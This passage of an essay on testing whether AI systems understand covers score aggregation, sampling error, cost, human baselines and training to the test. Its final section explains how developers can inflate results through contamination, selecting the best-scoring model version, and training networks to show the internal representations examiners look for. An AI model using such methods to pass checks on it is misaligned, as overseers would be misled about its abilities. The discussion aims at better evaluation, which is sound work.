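The choice between these rules depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If all six are noisy measures of one underlying quality, averaging them makes sense because their errors partly cancel out. If each measures a necessary part of understanding, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another, just as a learner who parks well but ignores red lights should fail a driving test. The intended use also matters. A company that only wants boilers diagnosed might reasonably choose Alder, while one whose customers will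 ask which valves they can safely close should choose Birch.

Weighting the components is a compromise, but it makes the result depend on the weights. If the other five components are weighted equally, Birch overtakes Alder once "what if" answers count for more than about 30% of the total. We can't tell from the scores whether that weight should be 20%, which puts Alder ahead, or 40%, which puts Birch ahead.

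Requiring a minimum score on each component makes chance more important. If the examiner uses 50 questions per component, a score of 68 has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so Birch could easily fall below 60 on a second attempt. A system that deserved to pass and had a 90% chance of passing each component would pass all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶) if the errors were independent. With 400 questions per component, the standard error falls to 2.3 points.

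Neither rule is much use until someone checks what its results predict. Researchers could score 50 systems on the six components, deploy them in untested conditions, and see whether the scores predicted success better than held-out accuracy and size did. If they didn't, the criterion would have little practical use, however well it matched a philosophical account of understanding.

### Cost and human standards

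Testing six components takes more resources than testing one. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips, or about six weeks on a single chip. That is little computing by the standards of AI companies, but it covered only fixed questions with automatic marking. Transfer tests may require further training, and someone has to write the "what if" questions and study the model's internals.

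An examiner can save money by first testing the component a system is most likely to fail. If the criterion sets a minimum for each component, the examiner can stop at the first clear failure, whereas an average requires all six scores. Bean and colleagues also point out that a small set of well-chosen questions can be more valid than a larger set, and cheaper to run. Even so, such testing may not be worth the effort for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

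Another objection is that such tests judge machines by human standards, which can make a machine look better than it is. According to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on correlations that people wouldn't normally notice.

Human standards can also be too strict, especially if examiners compare machines with idealised people instead of real ones. Giving people the same test could address this, but only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review included a comparison with people. Examiners can also accept answers in forms that suit the machine. Bieger and Thórisson say that an explanation need not be in ordinary language, as long as it identifies the causes that matter and leaves out the rest. Internal evidence would be missing for many private models, and an examiner should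 report it as missing, because scoring it as zero would confuse secrecy with lack of understanding.

### Training to the test

Publishing a test makes it easier to pass for the wrong reasons. The simplest problem is contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. This can happen even when developers act in good faith. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. This suggests that some of their earlier success came from memory.

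Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve the problem, because developers can still choose whichever version of a model scores best. Suppose a company trains 100 versions, each of which would get 70% of all possible questions right, and tests them on the same 400 secret questions. The standard error is 2.3 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 76%. If the company releases that version and reports its score, the result will be about 6 points too high, even though no version was trained on the questions and none is better than the rest. A whole field can do the same over several years by keeping the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark.

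Examiners can reduce these effects by limiting the number of attempts, writing new questions for each round, and generating problems automatically with fresh details. But developers who know the format can generate millions of practice problems. They could train a model on "what if" questions about heating systems, or reward it for explanations that help observers predict its answers. Developers could train for every component in the table, including internal evidence, since they could in principle train a network to have whatever representation the examiners look for.

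Such practice isn't always cheating. A model that trains on enough different circuits may come to understand circuits, just as a person learns arithmetic by practising enough different problems. Examiners therefore need to check whether the practice has improved anything beyond the test, as Anthropic did with its separate audits of Claude. An examiner could publish five of the six components and keep the details of the sixth secret, choosing a different one each year. If scores on the published five rose while the score on the secret one stayed the same, the developers had probably been training to the test.
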